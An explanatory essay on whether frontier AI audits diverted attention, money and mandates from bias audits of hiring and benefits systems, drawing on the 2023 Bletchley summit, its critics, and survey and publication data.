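# Did Auditing Frontier AI Models Displace Attention to Present-Day Harms?

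## Two kinds of AI audit and what the displacement claim says

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, usually by someone other than the people who built it. The term covers two practices with different histories. An algorithm audit examines one automated system in use, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and most often checks whether the system treats the people it scores unequally. A frontier audit examines a frontier model or the company that develops it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Frontier audits usually look for severe risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a virus.

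Since 2023, critics have argued that frontier auditing drew attention, money and official backing away from algorithm audits, and so from the people those audits protect. Others reply that the two kinds of audit support each other, or that something else caused the loss. The dispute is hard to settle partly because both sides use "displaced" to mean several different things, and evidence about one often reveals little about the others.

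### Algorithm audits

Algorithm audits grew out of field experiments in the social sciences. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers résumés that differ only in a signal of race or gender, often the name, and compare the replies. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) notes that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) uses a narrower definition from the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt: "a process of investigating the functionality and impact of decision-making algorithms". Functionality audits examine how an algorithm works, while impact audits, including the bias audits in this dispute, examine its outputs for bias and other distortions.

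Many different people can conduct an algorithm audit, including academics, journalists, regulators and auditors paid by the employer. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) distinguishes black-box audits, which rely only on the system's outputs, from audits with privileged access to model weights, training data or documentation. A black-box audit of a public product needs nobody's permission. Some audits also draw on affected communities, the groups that an AI system is used on or that bear its effects. The paper cites Mozilla's RegretsReporter, which drew on users' perspectives to find patterns of harm that researchers alone would have missed.

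Suppose an auditor finds that a screening tool passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men on to interview, so the selection rates are 30% and 50%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 30/50, or 0.60. The DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the ratio this way for New York City's bias audit law. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

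A ratio of 0.60 is below the usual yardstick of 0.8, known as the "four-fifths rule". The rule comes from guidelines issued in 1978 by four US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination. Under the current text (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcers generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. They may still act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger one based on small numbers.

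That exception matters because small samples can produce low ratios by chance. If a tool passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.60, and a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that wide less than one time in a hundred. If it passes 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio is still 0.60, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 65 times in a hundred. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give a similar example in which a firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated bias against men. They stress that 0.8 has only ever been a rule of thumb. Courts usually prefer formal tests of significance, and a ratio below 0.8 is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a finding of disparate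 impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that falls harder on one group.

A proven disparity is also not enough to win a discrimination case. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a claim proceeds in US employment law. The claimant first shows the disparity. The employer may then justify the tool as a business necessity. If that succeeds, the claimant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer as well. For a complex AI tool, this can mean training a rival model. Most claimants lack the computing power, data and expertise to do so, and developers guard their own models and data as trade secrets. The access a claimant needs to act on a bias audit can therefore be very hard to get, even though the audit's arithmetic is easy.

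### Frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of the other practice. Under this definition, an outside auditor uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. That information may include the model's internals, details of its training, governance records and interviews with staff. The auditor examines the company as a whole, because harm can arise from a model used only internally or from theft. The proposal covers four categories of risk, from deliberate misuse to effects such as addiction to AI.

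Much of this is planned but not yet done. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers that grant more access usually do so through private contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor publishes. The planned audit would produce a report stating its scope, its conclusions and how much confidence they deserve. The board and perhaps a regulator would get the full version, and everyone else would get a summary or redacted version. A rejected job applicant can check an impact ratio with a calculator, but nobody outside the company could check most of a frontier audit, so readers have to trust the auditor.

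Frontier audits often include a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, whether or not anyone has been harmed. In the simplest design, one group of people attempts a task with the model, another attempts it without the model, and evaluators compare how often each group succeeds.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, 68.8% of the people with AI models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a ratio of about 1.25 that narrowly missed statistical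 significance. The main measure was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with the models did, as did 5 of the 76 without.

That result does not prove that the models were no help. There were so few successes in either group that the uncertainty around the ratio stretches from about a quarter to more than two and a half. The result also depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked at a computer rather than a lab bench, and access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares the published studies that had human participants. Their results range from no significant help to the large gain in that computer-based study. One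 model, Claude Opus 4, fell in between, with a 2.53-fold improvement.

Both kinds of audit use nearly the same calculation. They divide one group's success rate by another's, and the result is unreliable when the groups are small. In a bias audit, the people are usually real applicants, and a low ratio is evidence that some of them have already been harmed. But in a capability evaluation, they are volunteers assigned to groups at random, and the ratio bears on a harm that may never happen, to people nobody can yet identify. This partly explains why affected communities have an obvious place in a bias audit and a much less obvious one in a frontier audit.

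Both kinds of audit also leave gaps. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that auditors mostly test general-purpose models in isolation or treat finished applications as black boxes, so they overlook the prompts, filters and databases in between. A hiring tool built on a well-audited model could still treat applicants unequally because of something the employer's supplier added. Neumann and Singh want audits of whole systems to complement tests of models. Brundage and colleagues likewise say that frontier audits need to be complemented by assessments of particular high-risk uses.

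### Auditing before 2023, and what changed

The best-known algorithm audit of the earlier period is Gender Shades (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes other audits of recruitment, online housing markets and the allocation of public resources. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allowed similar scrutiny of lenders' models.

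Coverage was still patchy. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a systematic review of algorithm audits, found that discrimination in recommendation algorithms and language processing had received negligible attention. Frontier auditing centres on language models, so there was little established practice of auditing these models for bias for it to displace.

In 2023 the most capable models became a political subject in their own right. A public call for a moratorium on advanced AI research drew wide support, and in November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI. Critics responded to the summit with an open letter. Work on discrimination continued that year, so any displacement did not bring it to an abrupt halt. New York City adopted its bias audit rules in April, and in May the EEOC published *Title VII and AI* (2023), which explains how the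 employment title of the Civil Rights Act applies to AI hiring tools.

### What the displacement claim says

A present-day harm is one that AI systems already cause to identifiable people, such as a biased hiring score or a wrongful benefits decision. The displacement claim is that there is less auditing of such harms than there would have been without frontier auditing. This is narrower than what *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the Distraction Argument, that a focus on existential risk diverts talent, funding and attention from harms already falling on marginalised communities. Someone could accept that this focus has been distracting and still doubt that it prevented any audits.

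Displacement could affect four things in different ways. Public attention is what people read and worry about. Money pays for auditors. An official mandate is the set of tasks and risks that a public body is told to work on, and a legal duty is something a company must do whether or not any public body is interested. A pound spent on a virus trial cannot also pay for a bias audit. Legislators have limited time to write legal duties, but two duties can be in force together without either weakening the other. A duty can also remain in law after the money and mandate that made it effective are gone.

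Much of the evidence in this debate concerns shares of attention or funding, and a share can fall while the amount stays the same. Suppose a country spends £2m a year on AI audits, half of it on bias audits. If new money for frontier audits raises the total to £11m, the share spent on bias audits falls from 50% to 9%, even though they still receive £1m. For public attention, the share may be closer to what matters, since an audience's time is limited, but for budgets it can be badly misleading.

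Unfortunately the level does not settle the matter either. Write B for the amount now spent on auditing present-day harms and C for the amount that funders would have spent had frontier auditing never existed. The money displaced is

D = C − B.

In the example, B is £1m. If C is also £1m, nothing was displaced. But if funders had been about to triple the budget for bias audits and chose frontier audits instead, C is £3m and the displacement is £2m, even though the accounts would show no cut. C could also be lower than B if concern about frontier models brought in money and some of it went to bias work. D would then be negative, meaning that frontier audits had helped bias audits.

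Nobody can observe C, so the claim has to rest on indirect evidence that three conditions hold. The two kinds of audit must draw on a shared pool, such as one agency's budget or the same few specialists. Some of that pool must have moved from the older work to the newer. And the older work must have been likely to continue or grow if the newer work had never started. This last condition, the counterfactual test, is the hardest to meet, and arguments on both sides tend to skip it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), for example, judges the Distraction Argument largely unsupported, noting that attention and resources are not always zero-sum and citing steady or growing search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations in that field. This is decent evidence that interest and funding did not fall, but it doesn't show whether they would have grown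 faster otherwise, and it doesn't cover mandates or legal duties.

The recent history of the 0.8 rule shows why the counterfactual matters. In 2026 the EEOC announced plans to rescind its part of the guidelines that contain the rule, with final action projected for November, according to the law firm Ogletree. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency later sent the rescission to the White House for review. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* reports that the Justice Department accused the EEOC of issuing guidelines that pushed employers towards race-based decisions. This dispute is about civil rights law and would probably have happened even if nobody had ever audited a frontier model. In the formula, B and C fall together and D stays at zero, however much auditing disappears. The legal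 duty is also separate from the mandate. Ogletree notes that employers remain liable for disparate impact under the statute, and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it.

Four explanations are in play:

- Displacement: frontier risk absorbed talent, money and attention that would otherwise have gone to harms people already suffer, which is the Distraction Argument applied to audits.
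- Complementarity: the two kinds of work support each other or at least do not compete, a view that gains some support from *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review that found a great deal of safety research on practical problems in current systems.
- A common outside cause: party politics or lobbying did the damage, as in the account of the former EEOC chair Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, who describes a Trump administration attack on disparate-impact protection just as employers are adopting AI screening.
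- Long-standing neglect: audits of discrimination were already thin, and already remote from the communities concerned, before frontier auditing began, a drift that scholars of the older field experiments had described by 2021, according to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*.

These can be true together. A hostile government might cut a programme that was never well funded, while the specialists who ran it move to better-paid work on frontier models.

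## The 2023 Bletchley Park summit and the open letter against it

The argument over frontier risk and present-day harm became public because of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in an open letter that he had chosen the wrong dangers to focus on and the wrong people to invite.

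### What the government put on the agenda

The UK government published five objectives for the summit on 4 September, and its short introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), explained the scope. The summit would concentrate on the dangers of misuse, where a frontier model helps someone mount a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control, where an advanced system acts against human intentions. Officials also named bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation, but thought that existing international bodies and domestic policy could deal with those best. Britain's domestic policy was set out in the AI regulation white paper of March 2023, which initially proposed no new law and left existing regulators to apply broad principles.

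This official policy treated work on frontier models and work on present-day harms as complementary. That approach works only if somebody actually addresses present-day harms, and a white paper without legal force did little to guarantee that.

The UK government's programme for the first day did include bias, in the fourth of four roundtables on risk. That roundtable, on the integration of frontier AI into society, also covered elections, crime and global inequality. On the second day Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts.

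Officials planned for about 100 participants, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) put the final number at roughly 150. The government's list of attendees has 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry bodies and 27 governments. Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Attendees included the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades founded. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, two research groups that study harms from systems in use, also attended, but no trade union did.

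### The open letter

The TUC, a federation of 48 British trade unions, coordinated the letter with Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. Amnesty International, Liberty, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed it. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about existential risks. They said many millions of people already felt AI's harms, such as losing a job to an algorithm, unfair profiling for a loan, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They added that small businesses and artists were losing out as a handful of companies gained power.

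The letter contains no call to stop testing frontier models and no mention of audits. The signatories wanted the communities most exposed to AI harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". They also argued that tackling today's harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", presenting the two goals as complementary. Cantwell-Corn was blunter in the press release for the letter, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, objecting to the "domination of AI policy by narrow interests".

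Across other statements and essays that year, critics argued that speculative risks crowd out documented ones because the firms that build the systems define the danger. The firms can do so, in this account, because the people already harmed are not part of the discussion.

### Speculative and documented risks

The first of these claims is older than frontier auditing. Crawford and Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016) that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm audits at Berkeley, titled her October 2023 essay in *The Atlantic* *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*. Damini Satija, the head of Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, made the claim most explicitly when she warned against a summit led by talk of existential threats "at the expense of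 those experiencing the sharpest human rights impacts" of AI.

When Sunak praised AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters, Satija replied that an earlier British experiment had unfairly put disabled people through fraud investigations, and that the Dutch tax authorities had used a discriminatory system to look for fraud in claims for child benefits. These cases are good evidence of harm, but much weaker evidence that concern about frontier risk caused anyone to neglect it. Long-standing neglect is a better explanation, because Amnesty published its Dutch research in 2021, before the summit, and a government keen to catch benefit fraud has its own reasons for not examining its tools closely.

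The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, came closer to the evidence that the claim needs. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, they wrote that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Inside one company, the two kinds of work may well draw on the same budget, so the shared pool is plausible here. But technology companies were laying off staff of many kinds that year, and the cuts might have come anyway. Lazar and Nelson wanted safety research to be "sociotechnical", with researchers studying AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, but they did not want less of it.

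The summit's own papers also blur the division between speculative and documented risks. *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper the UK government circulated beforehand, has a section on societal harms that covers misinformation, jobs and bias. It singles out recruitment, lending and healthcare as fields where biased decisions can do serious damage, and treats discrimination as a kind of alignment problem, because the system is behaving in ways its developers did not intend. It also describes criminals already using AI to run scams and steal login details. Cyber misuse, one of the summit's headline risks, had victims in 2023, so "remote" was a fair description of human extinction but not of the whole agenda.

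Still, a mention in a discussion paper is a small commitment. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union affirmed that fairness and bias mitigation needed attention, but adopted an agenda only for frontier risk. The fourth roundtable was more direct, and its chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, reported in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) that frontier AI posed an existential threat to democracy, human rights and fairness. The group asked for evaluations that include "societal metrics" and account for how people use a model in practice.

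A week later the organisers answered their critics before Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Emran Mian, a senior official, thought the press had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about extinction. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, described a demonstration by the new AI Safety Institute. When its researchers gave a model cues that the user was working class, the model offered less ambitious advice. Correspondence studies use the same design, so the institute, founded to test frontier models, was running something very like a bias audit in its first week. Clifford also conceded that the summit had focused particularly on catastrophic risk, and that governments disagreed about whether bias was a safety issue.

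None of this settles what would have happened without the summit. Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that the alternative was "nothing at all", and certainly not a better event. If he is right, the summit did not displace a meeting on discrimination, because nobody was about to hold one. That is only a judgement, but other diplomatic work on rights did continue. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which several governments praised at Bletchley, opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain signed it on the first day. The summit more plausibly used up ministers' and officials' time, which is very hard to trace.

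### Who defined the danger

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that they defined frontier models as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excludes every model on the market. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called the term a moving target that kept existing models away from regulation and attention. In September the UK government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

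However, the government's definition covered models that "match or exceed" the best existing ones, not only those that exceed them. This included GPT-4 and its rivals, so Strait's objection applies much more to the companies' wording than to the summit's. Narrower systems were covered only if they had dangerous capabilities of their own. Programs that rank résumés or flag benefit claims, the open letter's main subject, would not qualify, and both definitions left out most present-day harm.

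The critics' second claim, that the companies set the agenda to suit themselves, is plausible, but the public record does not prove it. The companies did have motives. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists several ways in which talk of existential risk benefits them: it makes a product look powerful, attracts staff and investors, and lets a company call for regulation that its ordinary products escape. Academics and campaigners can serve those interests without meaning to. But these motives do not show that the risk is unreal or that the firms set the agenda. The government's introduction describes early talks with frontier developers and a ministerial roundtable with civil society groups, and it attributes the definition of frontier AI to both kinds of source.

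The companies did take on one mild obligation at Bletchley, under a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and firms including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as parties to the discussion that produced the plan. The document includes "significant societal harms" among the subjects for testing, alongside national security, but Clifford told MPs that the agreement covered "the most extreme risks". He added that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

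That weakness was a large part of Amba Kak's objection in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023). Kak, the executive director of AI Now, thought a voluntary consensus would stay fragile until legislators wrote it into law. She also asked what would happen to systems already on the market with known effects on jobs and privacy. But her main subject at the summit was the concentration of power. A few companies control the chips, cloud computing and data that large models need, and the push towards ever larger models makes everyone else depend on them more. This complaint differs from the distraction argument and targets the frontier developers and their suppliers. Someone who shares it might well want more auditing of those firms.

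### Who was in the room

The complaint about representation is the best supported of the three. Kak told the second day's meeting that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". Twelve of the civil society participants signed a joint statement, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. They pointed out that the government had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI and that they could not speak for the communities affected. Kate Bell of the TUC made the same point about workers, who had no seat although employers were already using AI to help decide whom to hire and fire.

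In its defence, the UK government counted 24 events in the run-up to the summit, and its summary of them shows that participants raised bias and discrimination. But the four official events with outside partners took place between 11 and 25 October, more than a month after ministers had published the objectives, so those who attended had little chance of changing the agenda.

This complaint can be right even if work on frontier models displaced no attention to present-day harms. If the government had spent nothing on frontier models, unions and benefit claimants would still have had no say in which AI harms public bodies investigate. Conversely, a summit full of trade unionists could have voted to move the whole budget for bias audits into virus trials. Representation matters to auditing because whoever sets the questions decides which harms an auditor looks for. An attendance list can help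 answer Kak's question, "safety for whom?", but it cannot measure displacement.

The people who attended also did not divide as expected between present-day harms and extreme risks. The twelve signatories of the joint statement included Raji, Nelson and the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. They asked governments to enforce existing law and to require independent testing of AI systems "at all stages of their development and deployment", which covers both bias audits and frontier audits.

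### Attempts to bridge the two agendas

Some scholars had been working on this split for years. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its impacts are, how certain they are and how extreme. A biased hiring tool, for example, might use today's technology and still entrench inequality for decades. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same policy for different reasons. Access for outside auditors could attract such an agreement. In *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher wanted to assess particular risks separately from the politics of risk, and warned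 that a long fight could leave both short- and long-term risks unmanaged.

Bristow and colleagues went further and argued that people who worry about AI do not divide neatly into two camps, because they disagree on many questions, including whether open-source models are dangerous and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. The deepest disagreement they found was over how likely AI is to escape human control, which leads to disagreements about how to divide resources and how far giving resources to one concern takes them from another. They proposed that governments assign different concerns to different teams, and that researchers test the disputed claims empirically. Their argument is persuasive about opinions, but it does not settle whether displacement occurred, because a budget can shift from one kind of audit to another even if nobody involved holds an extreme view.

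Two weeks after Bletchley, Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) also brought safety researchers together with specialists in fairness and accountability. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* later proposed areas for joint work. Janet Haven, of the research institute Data & Society, argued in a statement to the US Senate that laws against present-day harms would also create lasting means of evaluation, which could then detect new risks.

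Broadening "safety" to include present-day harms drew criticism from opposing sides. During the summit, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, noted that many people applauded the reference to current harms, but was uneasy that the speech still based policy on the idea of "safe AI". The investor Mike Solana complained in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that the broad definition confuses the survival of civilisation with the diversity of people in generated pictures.

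A more careful account of why bridging may fail came two years later from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take both immediate and long-term risks seriously and accept that work on each could in theory inform the other. In their view this breaks down once people reason from longtermism, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions now. Suppose that a policy lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and that the future could hold a trillion lives. Its expected value is then

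0.000001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives,

which is more than almost any measure against discrimination could promise. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are only opinions, and that a right to fair treatment is not a quantity which a big enough number elsewhere can outweigh.

The criticism has force against anyone who sets priorities this way, but it applies less well to Bletchley. Clifford's case to MPs rested on models due in 2024 and what hostile people might do with them, and wanting those models tested doesn't require a theory about trillions of future lives. AlgorithmWatch itself wants "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", which could include frontier audits of some kind.

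### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Clifford also told MPs that the next hosts, South Korea and France, had agreed that their meetings would be AI safety summits, but the word "safety" soon disappeared from the title. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute among the participants in the May 2024 meeting. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, but frontier risk remained one of its main topics. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks setting out when a model's risks would be intolerable and what they would do in that case.

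The real break from Bletchley came in Paris in February 2025. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and the US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Full Fact reported in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that dozens of countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Britain declined, citing national security and global governance, and the United States did not sign either. India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 under the headings of people, planet and progress, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes. Some developers there voluntarily committed to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures.

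The later summits adopted much of the vocabulary that the open letter's signatories had wanted, and the testing pledge in New Delhi addressed their concerns slightly. But no summit declaration created a duty to audit a hiring tool or a benefits system. Frontier testing lost its central place on the programme and continued mainly through government institutes and the companies' own frameworks. If frontier risk had been the main thing keeping present-day harms off the agenda, those harms should have received more attention once frontier testing became less central. In Paris, much of that attention went to investment and national competitiveness instead. This is one short series of meetings, and governments changed during it, but it is some evidence against the idea that frontier risk and present-day harms were each other's main rivals for attention.

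The distraction argument has outlasted the summits' focus on frontier risk. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a later essay in Noema, still describes political energy as clustering around speculative future systems, citing laws and official bodies that include the British institute and a section of the EU's AI Act.

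## Measuring attention: survey experiments and counts of what gets tested

People on both sides argued about distraction for years with very little data. Researchers have since measured what the public worries about, what scientists publish and which tests developers report. The counts of tests relate most closely to auditing, but they are the hardest to interpret.

### Experiments on public concern

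Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about its present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" questions were about how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" questions were about whether the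 outcome would occur within ten years, and "impact" questions were about how significant it would be.

The catastrophic headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe. On a scale of 1 to 5, readers rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. If such warnings distract people, the same readers should have given immediate harms lower ratings. For the most part they didn't:

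| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophic headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

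The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few results would appear significant by chance. The only effect in the table that meets the usual 0.05 threshold comes from the first experiment, where reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm.

In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction argument predicts, though the difference just misses statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample and found a small increase. The p-value of that later estimate implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, although a small one remains possible.

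Concern about present harms was also high to begin with. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, responded to the study by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

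This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people stop caring about bias, but much weaker evidence about displacement. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas spending more of a fixed budget on one risk leaves less for the others. Most of the control group had probably already heard plenty about AI and extinction by 2024, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines after a year of news. Members of the public also do not decide what auditors examine, so officials could spend all their time on virus risks while public concern about hiring tools stayed unchanged.

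In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes summarized the result more modestly than the paper's title does, saying that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also reads the result narrowly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review discusses the result alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

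### Whether the warnings captured the public

A test of campaign messages in October 2025 did force people to choose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans four messages about AI at a time and asked which they found most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. The 18 messages covered six themes, three for each. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about weapons of mass destruction did only modestly well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

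The researchers say early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they presumably hoped for a different result, which makes this one more credible. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction warnings have captured the public's attention. But people can find a message unpersuasive even if they have read about little else, so the test measures appeal better than attention. Search data provide a little more evidence about attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, the statement on extinction risk that leading AI scientists signed that May, and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

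The same test gives little reason to expect a popular movement for bias audits. Inequality, the theme nearest to discrimination, also did poorly, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to it more than other age groups did. Little in these results suggests that the public would turn to impact ratios if extinction warnings stopped.

Older search data support the same conclusion. After the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, and several prominent researchers on present-day harms gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a simple statistical model of the search data that controls for general interest in AI, interest in existential risk mostly had no detectable effect on interest in these subjects and people. The exceptions were a modest rise for the Algorithmic Justice League and a modest fall for copyright.

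The release of ChatGPT complicates all such comparisons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests that it increased interest and investment in generative AI, which in turn led to more concern about existential risk. It could easily have raised concern about bias as well, in which case the two concerns would have risen together even if neither contributed to the other.

Public opinion also offers only limited reassurance because, as Trippenbach and colleagues note, elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues the public ranks low. The public ranks AI low, behind war, climate change and unemployment. So the attention that matters most for auditing is that of a fairly small number of officials, funders and specialists, and none of these surveys measured it.

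### What researchers publish

Counts of published papers are one measure of specialists' attention. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts papers at six leading AI conferences. Papers on fairness and bias rose from 212 in 2023 to 408 in 2024 and 462 in 2025, while papers on security and safety rose from 276 to 521 and then 641. Both more than doubled in two years. Fairness and bias also grew from 19% to 26% of the total across the four topics in the count (a paper can appear under more than one). Transparency and explainability barely grew, from 393 papers to 405, so if safety research held back any other topic at these conferences, it was probably this one.

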